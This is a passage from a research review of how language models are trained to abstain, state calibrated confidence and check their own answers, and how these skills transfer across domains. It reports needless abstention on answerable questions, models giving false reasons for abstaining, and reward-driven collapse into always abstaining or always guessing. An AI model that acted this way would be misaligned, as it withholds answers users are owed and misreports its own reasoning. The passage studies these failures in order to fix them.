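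| Test questions | Before training | R-Tuning | Three-valued reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (familiar) | 39 / 6 / 55 | 25 / 57 / 18 | 35 / 54 / 12 | 43 / 41 / 17 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72 / 1 / 27 | 55 / 36 / 9 | 61 / 32 / 6 | 68 / 24 / 9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 56 / 0 / 44 | 28 / 66 / 7 | 39 / 57 / 4 | 58 / 33 / 10 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 82 / 0 / 18 | 10 / 88 / 2 | 72 / 18 / 10 | 80 / 9 / 11 |

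The models learned something about which questions they could answer, and it carried over from web searches to biomedicine. On BioASQ, the share of right answers among those they attempted rose from 56% before training to 81% with R-Tuning, 86% with KARL and 91% with the three-valued reward. Abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged.

Abstention training carried over less well to a new format. On ARC-Challenge, R-Tuning abstained on 88% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 82% to 84%. Its abstentions had little to do with whether the model knew the answer. With the three-valued reward and with KARL, accuracy on the answered questions reached 88%.

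The three-valued reward still lowered the share of correct answers on BioASQ by 17 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on each such group makes abstention more likely. In their run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on everything and then stopped learning because all its answers earned the same reward.

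KARL penalizes an abstention as much as an error if any answer in the group is right, and rewards it as much as a right answer if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a two-valued reward to build up accuracy. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for every first-stage question, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

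KARL's rule also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right, and the other G − 1 members of the group all attempt an answer. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining earns +1 only if all the others are wrong, so it averages 2(1−p)^(G−1) − 1. Answering pays when

$$p > (1-p)^{G-1}$$

For a group of eight, this means a chance of about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-valued reward. Some of KARL's higher accuracy therefore comes from answering more often, and it also produced more wrong answers than the three-valued reward on all four test sets. On BioASQ, right answers rose by 18.7 points and wrong answers by 5.5. That is a good trade unless a wrong answer does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

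Over-abstention can be much worse in new domains than in the training domain. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about how things are related. R-Tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 49% to 41% on ParaRel and from 65% to 15% on science questions. Their method instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least half of ten sampled answers agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. The model trained this way had 52% accuracy on the science questions when "unsure" answers were counted as abstentions.

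A narrow training set may be part of the cause. An, Lou and colleagues used R-Tuning to train the same model on broader trivia questions. On the same science set, their model scored 0.70 for answering known questions, compared with 0.32 in An and Xu's experiment. The two studies also graded answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Training on unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognize unanswerable questions. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples from subjects including mathematics, medicine and ethics. They then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of which lacked information needed to solve them. The model received a small reward for abstaining on these and a larger one if it also identified what was missing.

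On test questions from largely the same collections as the training data, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks not used in training, from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA and from 82% to 91% on SelfAware. Abstention on answerable Abstain-QA questions rose only from 15% to 17%, so the model became somewhat better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. But the training examples covered many subjects, so the experiment mainly tests transfer to new question sets rather than to new subjects.

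Much of the ability to abstain was present before training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, including one with an unanswerable question, the untrained model's abstention rate on the familiar collections rose from 9% to 59%. Needless abstention also rose, from 19% to 23%.

Training on unanswerable questions also reduced the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly, to 57%, compared with 68% for a version trained without unanswerable questions. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined 36% of answerable questions instead of 20%.

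Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, found much poorer transfer. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, where each question comes with a passage and concerns a particular date. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965. They then tested the models on three question sets that don't depend on dates, including SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions.

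Reinforcement learning reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct abstentions on these questions from 1,266 to 11, and its needless ones from 1,047 to 4. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062, and its needless ones from 19 to 330. On the other two sets, both multiple-choice, no version abstained on more than 18% of the unanswerable questions.

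The reward explains much of the collapse after reinforcement learning. A right answer earned up to 2 points and a correct abstention earned 1, while wrong answers and needless abstentions earned 0. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier training set were unanswerable. If a model can't distinguish these from the answerable questions, and gets a share c of the answerable questions right, answering everything earns up to 2 × 0.876 × c points per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0.124. Guessing therefore earns more once c is above about 7%.

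By the same calculation, if half the training questions are unanswerable, abstaining on everything is the better strategy unless c is above 50%. When Zhou and colleagues tried this mix, the model did start abstaining on everything. On the easier dated questions, however, they report that reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than fine-tuning. The model may therefore have learned some cues that work only on those questions, along with a general habit of answering.

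### Why the transfer results disagree

| Study | Base model | Trained on | New test | Result on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, factual questions | Three other factual sets | Wrong answers fell from 56% to 22% of all questions; right answers fell from 29% to 28% |
| Gao and colleagues, KARL | Llama-3.1-8B | Web-search questions | Biomedicine | Wrong answers fell from 44% to 10% of all questions; right answers rose from 56% to 58% |
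| An and Xu, R-Tuning | Llama-3-8B | Fill-in-the-blank relations | Science | Right answers fell from 65% to 15% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Mixed subjects, then math | Abstain-QA | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% |
| Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Dated questions | SQuAD 2.0 | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 13% to 69% |
| Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Dated questions | SQuAD 2.0 | Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 83% to 1% |

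The first three rows cover questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and the last three cover unanswerable questions, so they measure different abilities. The models also differ in size, and the smallest had the worst collapse. But the reward probably matters more than either of these differences. Wei, Gao and their colleagues penalized errors more than appropriate abstentions, while Zhou and colleagues scored errors the same as needless abstentions and included few questions on which abstaining was right. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

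The tendency to abstain seems to transfer easily in both directions. R-Tuning made models abstain too much on science they knew, and Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning made a model answer almost everything. Small changes to the training data can shift this tendency. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and rewrote only the responses. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made four small models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as definite answers made the models abstain less often.

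The ability to judge which questions to abstain on transfers less completely than the general tendency to abstain. It transferred from web searches to biomedicine, but models trained with R-Tuning mostly lost it when the format changed to multiple choice. To distinguish this ability from the general tendency, a study needs to report how often a model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly, as well as how often it abstains overall in the new domain.

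### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. To see how this affects abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions had false premises, outdated facts, missing context, unclear intent, or answers that were unknown or depended on opinion.

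In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally made their abstention worse. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

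A two-valued reward would produce this result if nearly all the training problems were solvable. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of another model saved after each stage of its post-training, and abstention declined in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Model size made almost no difference, even between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The language model that graded the responses was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

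Some newer reasoning models still perform worse on unanswerable questions than their instruction-tuned versions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven such pairs and again attributed the difference to reasoning training. The reasoning models' responses to unanswerable questions were also at least as long as their responses to answerable ones.

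Training can reverse some of this loss, even when the training covers a different subject. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain on math problems and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes history, medicine and geography. Its average F1 score for abstention, which falls with both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as a training setting was raised from 0.2 to 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned model of similar size scored 0.59, so the method helped only at higher settings. Results also vary by type of question. *TIAR* (2026) reports that one of its 8-billion-parameter models trained to abstain caught every unanswerable question in one category but only 47% in another.

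### When the prompt offers "Unknown"

Models also abstain more when a prompt merely offers abstention as an option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025, revised 2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

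The wording of the extra option hardly mattered, since models chose words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" nearly as often. One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% of them right. But when asked why they had abstained, the models answered at least 94% of the time that the problem was objectively unanswerable.

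Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate abstention without being uncertain. The 66% figure only partly supports this, because guessing would get half the problems right. If the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on about a third of these problems. If a user wants an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, abstaining on these problems as a group would have been correct. Adding "Unknown" as an option also makes the task harder, because the model must distinguish a false conclusion from one that the premises leave open. The models did choose "Unknown" far more often on other problems where it was the right answer.

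Still, models are less useful when they abstain on problems they could solve, and Ling and colleagues link this behavior to training. In the Gemma family of open models, the instruction-tuned versions of the smaller models chose "Unknown" more often than the untuned versions. The difference largely disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

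## Experiments that train models to state their confidence

A model trained to abstain applies the same confidence threshold for every user. If a model gives each answer a probability of being correct, a hospital can accept only answers above 0.95 and a quiz player can accept anything above 0.5. For this to work in a new domain, correct answers must still tend to score higher than wrong ones (discrimination), and the scores must still match how often the answers are correct (calibration).

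### Confidence targets from repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state the accuracy observed at each level of agreement among ten sampled answers. If s is the share of samples that match the most common answer, and a(s) is the accuracy at that level, the target confidence is

$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. With the noise, the model used 81 different scores on trivia questions instead of 12, though its calibration and AUROC hardly changed.

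How often a model is right at a given level of agreement among its answers depends on the domain. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions that mostly have ten options, a model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. On easier questions, a model with the same agreement could be right much more often. A model that learns to convert agreement into confidence in one domain can therefore state the wrong confidence in another, even if answers with higher agreement are still more likely to be right.

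Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (grade-school math) and TriviaQA, first separately and then together. Training on GSM8K alone raised AUROC on new GSM8K problems from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut ECE from 0.75 to 0.04. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.80 on these problems, so a single stated score captured most of the same information.

The next table shows the version trained on all three sets. The last three rows cover new domains that differ in subject and partly in format: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), clinical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench).

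| Test questions | Accuracy before training | AUROC, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 21% | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 58% | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |

Before training, the model stated nearly the same confidence everywhere. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In all six sets, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.96, which suggests an average confidence of a little over 0.9. The low initial ECE on TruthfulQA was a coincidence, because the questions were easy enough that a constant score of about 0.9 was nearly right.

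Training on questions that GPT-4.1-mini mostly got wrong taught it to state lower confidence. This reduced ECE in medicine and law, but it probably made the model underconfident on TruthfulQA, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 even though the model's confidence became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the other model in the study, ECE on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18. Llama improved much more than GPT-4.1-mini in medicine, with its AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.71 and its ECE falling from 0.27 to 0.09.

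Part of the difference in accuracy between the training sets and the new domains comes from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They removed many training questions on which all ten answers agreed, so that high scores would not dominate. This lowered accuracy from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. They did not remove questions from TruthfulQA or MetaMedQA this way.

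### Training on one domain at a time

The versions trained on a single set form a transfer matrix. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.53, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68, 0.05 | 0.61, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.62, 0.08 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.83, 0.08 |

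Training raised average AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, from 0.60 to 0.76 when the training and test domains matched and to 0.65 when they differed, so about a third of the improvement carried over to other domains. It lowered ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.59 to 0.06 within domains and to 0.16 across them, so about four-fifths of the improvement carried over. With Llama-3.1-70B, about a quarter of the improvement in AUROC and about half of the improvement in ECE carried over.

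The level transferred well here because the untrained model was far too confident on all three sets, so lowering its scores by a large amount was right for each. The model did not need that correction on TruthfulQA. The worst ECE in the matrix, 0.38, is partly because training on trivia cut the model's accuracy on the math problems from 21% to 6%.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question that produced more agreement. After this training, AUROC for rating single answers fell slightly on misconceptions and medicine and stayed the same on law. Training on single ratings did not improve comparisons either. If both tasks relied on the same learned sense of certainty, training on one should have improved the other.

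Training on single ratings and comparisons together worked better than training on single ratings alone, raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.63 to 0.66 in law, and lowering ECE to 0.15 in both fields. The combined version also had more training examples, which may explain some of the gain. With Llama-3.1-70B, combined training improved single ratings but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

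Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines rather than two ways to express one uncertainty signal. The results could also mean that the models have one signal but learn to report it only in the format they have practiced. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model trained to give numerical scores will also be good at choosing which of its answers to send to a human reviewer.

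### From mathematics to short factual questions

Wu and colleagues tested a larger change of subject. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems, with the reward that is highest when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. They then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training.

In an earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues put a random confidence threshold in each prompt, and the model barely adjusted to it. The model abstained even at a threshold of 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1, where it should answer only if certain. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn one coherent strategy.

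The version that states its confidence did much better. In the table, BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and the calibration error is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | BeyondAIME | 29% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | BeyondAIME | 40% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
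| Qwen3-4B, before training | SimpleQA | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA | 55% | 0.556 | 0.451 |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 0.664 | 0.307 |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 44% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

The training improved the ranking of answers to trivia questions without teaching the model any trivia, so the model must have learned to use some sign of uncertainty that, unlike the length of a proof, is not specific to mathematics. Some of the gain may come from math training in general. Wu and colleagues did not use SimpleQA to test a model trained with ordinary rewards, but on BeyondAIME, ordinary rewards alone raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.786.

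Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable "meta-skill." The error of 0.459 matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's but is about 50% larger than Grok 4's, although they describe it as on par with both of these leading 2025 models. With an error this large, the model probably stated an average confidence of about 0.5 on questions it got right only 6% of the time.

This matters to anyone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept. With a cutoff of 0.5, the trained model correctly accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one on 54% of the SimpleQA questions. Always abstaining would have been correct on 94%, the share of questions the model answered wrongly. So on at least 40% of the questions, a false answer passed the cutoff.

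A second confidence score in the same study shows a sharper contrast. It comes from the critic, a separate network that the training method uses to predict the reward. The critic's predictions had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, at 0.061, but an error of 0.665 on SimpleQA, even though their AUROC of 0.734 was slightly higher than that of the stated confidence.

These results and the one on TruthfulQA suggest that a model's ranking of its answers by confidence transfers to a new domain better than the average level of its confidence scores. Differences in accuracy between domains would explain this, because scores that average 40% match a 40% success rate but not one of 6% or 80%. If so, the level should transfer well only between domains of similar accuracy, while the ranking should transfer in either case.

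### Tests that break the pattern

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, also trained on mathematics and tested on factual questions, using Qwen3-8B. They compared two methods that train stated confidence with their own method, CoCal, which does not change what the model writes. CoCal trains a small network to predict whether each answer is right, using the model's activations after the answer.

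The table gives averages over five math sets and five factual sets. Accuracy was between 54% and 64% on the math sets and about 31% on the factual ones.

| Confidence score | Math: ECE, AUROC | Factual: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary math training | 0.339, 0.723 | 0.612, 0.612 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.105, 0.857 | 0.354, 0.666 |
| Stated, DCPO | 0.139, 0.831 | 0.483, 0.624 |
| Small network, final model's answers only | 0.120, 0.876 | 0.176, 0.651 |
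| CoCal | 0.103, 0.884 | 0.104, 0.725 |

RLCR uses a reward that is algebraically the same as Wu and colleagues' and has the model write about its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. DCPO applies the confidence reward only to the words that state the score. Both methods calibrated the model fairly well on mathematics but left it badly overconfident on factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA. The scores were also much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. RLCR's AUROC, which measures this ranking, was only 0.054 higher on factual questions than that of a model with ordinary math training.

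CoCal contradicts the pattern more directly. Accuracy fell by half between the two domains, yet ECE stayed the same and AUROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.73. The network's average score was 0.59 on mathematics and between 0.33 and 0.44 on three of the factual sets, so it responded to the harder questions. (Counting agreement among ten sampled answers ranked the factual answers slightly better, at 0.739, but with an ECE of 0.322.)

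The choice of targets may partly explain the good calibration. The target for a right answer was the share of eight attempts at the question that succeeded, and the target for a wrong answer was 0. A question that the model gets right with probability q therefore has an average target of q², which is lower than q. These lower targets could offset overconfidence in a new domain. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a version trained with plain right-or-wrong targets also had an ECE of 0.13 or less on the same three factual sets.

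Ni and colleagues attribute CoCal's performance to the breadth of its training data, which consists of answers the model gave throughout its math training, including many early failures. A network of the same design, trained on the same number of answers from only the finished model, did almost as well on mathematics but clearly worse on factual questions.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, found cases that support each side. They studied agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as web search. They used the probabilities the model gave to its own words to compute 48 features of each run, including how sure the model was in its first and last steps and how much its certainty varied. Their confidence score was a weighted sum of these features, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

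The next table compares a calibrator trained outside the test domain with one trained on it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions, and GAIA consists of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC: trained elsewhere, trained there | ECE: trained elsewhere, trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 0.732, 0.729 | 0.070, 0.082 |
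| Short factual questions | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.629, 0.706 | 0.304, 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 0.792, 0.816 | 0.081, 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645, 0.644 | 0.504, 0.031 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.647, 0.686 | 0.118, 0.142 |

Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the runs as well as one trained on the exam, but its scores were far too high. Its confidence averaged about 0.6, while the agent succeeded on only about a tenth of the questions, judging by the other scores in the study.

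On GPQA, the ranking and the level of confidence both got worse. Zhang and colleagues found that different features predicted failure in the two domains. On the science questions, the most useful features described the first and last steps of a run, while on short factual questions they were spread more evenly across the run.

The pattern reversed on GAIA, where transfer gave better calibration but worse ranking than direct training. The calibrator trained on GAIA itself is a weak baseline, because agent runs are expensive and such datasets are small, so comparing the transferred calibrators with each other is more informative. Among them, more varied training data improved calibration much more than ranking. Calibrators trained on a single source had an ECE of about 0.26 on GAIA, while the one trained on seven sources with the same 48 features had an ECE of 0.13. AUROC rose only from 0.62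 to 0.64.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) provides a test of whether differences in accuracy are the only obstacle to transfer. If they are, transfer should be easy when accuracy is similar. The study used nine question sets in three domains (factual recall, logic and mathematics) and selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set.

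Kale trained predictors that estimate a model's chance of success before it writes an answer. One probe uses the activations after the answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A second predictor uses only the question's activations and is trained to match the first probe's estimates. These predictors transferred to new question sets within the same domain, where they had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than probes trained directly on right-or-wrong labels. Transfer between domains was "substantially worse", even though accuracy sometimes differed only moderately.

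Part of the difficulty may be that the predictors run before there is an answer to examine. Ni and colleagues tested a version of CoCal that reads only the question, and its ECE was 0.124 on mathematics and 0.268 on factual questions. The usual version, which reads the finished answer, had an ECE of about 0.10 on both. The two versions also had different training targets, which could explain the difference too.

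The proposed pattern therefore holds in some cases but not in general. A model's overall level of confidence transfers badly when the model learns its scores from a narrow range of difficulty and is then given questions outside that range, though broader training data can prevent much of this. Its ranking of answers by confidence also gets worse in most of the new domains, and a difference in accuracy doesn't explain that loss.

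### What labeled examples can repair

A wrong level is cheap to correct, since it may take only one number. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores z that a model gives to its answer options by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose two options have raw scores that differ by 2. The model gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.88 when the temperature T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. Developers choose T using questions with known answers.

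Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, show how much the source of those questions matters. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions from medicine, science and other subjects, fitting T either on general instructions and responses or on 1,000 questions like those in the test. They also tested their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model on general instructions while pushing it to spread its probabilities more evenly. The table gives ECE.

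| Model | Untreated | Temperature from general data | CALM, general data | Temperature from target questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on the wrong domain made calibration worse for two of the four models. CALM improved calibration for all four without any labels from the target domain, though it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 60% to 52%. It works by making predictions less certain, so it suits models that are overconfident in the new domain and could harm one that is already too cautious. A temperature fitted on questions from the target domain calibrated every model better than CALM did. Jin and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but not AUROC, so their comparison covers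 only the overall level of confidence.

Far fewer than 1,000 labeled examples can correct a large error in a model's average confidence. Accuracy measured on n labeled answers has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy, and this is at most 0.05 for 100 answers. A sample of 100 SimpleQA answers from Wu and colleagues' model would contain about six right ones, enough to show that its average confidence should be near 0.06 instead of 0.5. After that correction, a system with a cutoff of 0.5 would abstain on nearly every question, which is appropriate for a model that is so often wrong. But six right answers are too few to show how much more reliable an answer scored 0.9 is than one scored 0.6.

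Labels can improve the ranking only if they teach the system to use different signals. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, training on Humanity's Last Exam instead of MMLU-Pro cut ECE from 0.504 to 0.031 but left AUROC unchanged. Training on GPQA raised AUROC on that benchmark from 0.629 to 0.706 because the signs of failure were different. A few hundred examples can be enough for a simple calibrator. With 100 to 400 labeled runs on short factual questions, a weighted sum of features had lower and steadier errors than neural networks and other complex learners.

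Kale reports that the question-only predictors needed only 25 examples to outperform probes trained directly on the same number of labels, and that improvement leveled off at 300 to 400 examples. These figures understate the labeling required because the examples included estimates from the probe that reads finished answers, which Kale had trained on about a thousand labeled answers from the same domain.

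## Tests of models checking their own answers

Confidence training works best in a new domain when developers have some labeled answers from it, whereas self-verification is meant to work without them. A system can compare several of the model's answers to the same question, ask the model whether one answer is true, or have it write and answer questions about its own draft.

### Resampling and semantic entropy

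SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, flags sentences that the model's other responses contradict. Semantic entropy turns such disagreement into a number. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements it in three steps. The system samples several answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The system then adds up the probability p_c of each group c and computes

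$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked for a composer's birthplace ten times and answers Vienna seven times, Prague twice and Graz once. With these shares as probabilities, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30. The entropy depends only on how often each answer appears, so it is still 0.80 if the composer was born in Prague. If all ten answers are Vienna, the entropy is 0 whether Vienna is right or wrong.

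Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed their method only at "confabulations", a subset of hallucinations that they define as arbitrary wrong answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the question is phrased.

### Errors that every sample repeats

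Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer when resampled. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn". Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models.

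In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading test. The share would be higher if answers with the same meaning but different wording were counted as identical.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

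| Score | Science: varying errors | Science: consistent errors | Trivia: varying errors | Trivia: consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Semantic entropy fails on the consistent errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. The other two rows are more informative because they show that these errors are also harder to tell from right answers with methods that don't compare samples.

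There is little evidence on whether consistent errors are concentrated in particular subjects. Tan and colleagues used only two question sets, and the trend with model size was similar in both. For all four models, asking the model was worse at detecting consistent errors in science than in trivia, so these errors may be harder to catch in some subjects. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data could be one cause of consistent errors. If so, the errors should be more frequent in subjects where false beliefs are widespread, but their experiments don't test this.

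Consistent errors differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A second model could therefore catch many of these errors.

In long answers, resampled versions of a claim can also agree on something false because an earlier claim was false. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the individual claims in long responses by Qwen3 models. After a false claim, the next claim was 8% more likely to be false in the smallest model and 71% more likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in a run, and were nearly four times as common. For example, a model that has invented a prize will readily invent the year of the award, and resampling the sentence about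 the year leaves the invented prize in place.

### Asking whether an answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed showing a model a question and a possible answer and asking it directly whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "A" is the score, known as P(True).

Checking their own answers could help models even without new information, because recognizing a fact may be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right ones. When they later trained on unrelated facts, their ability to judge answers also declined more slowly than their ability to recall them.

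Davidson and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-5.4. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores that someone else proposed and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Assuming its judgments are independent, if two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model would accept the right score and reject the wrong one 70% of the time, and do the reverse 2.4% of the time.

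Earlier work had found almost no such benefit on factual questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), four Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to Natural Questions, a set of search queries. Filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at best and sometimes lowered it. On small Sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%.

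The source of the wrong answers probably explains much of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues' basketball test used wrong scores from outside the model. A model that checks its own error is judging the answer it found most plausible, which should be harder to reject. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the effect with

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{accuracy before checking}$$

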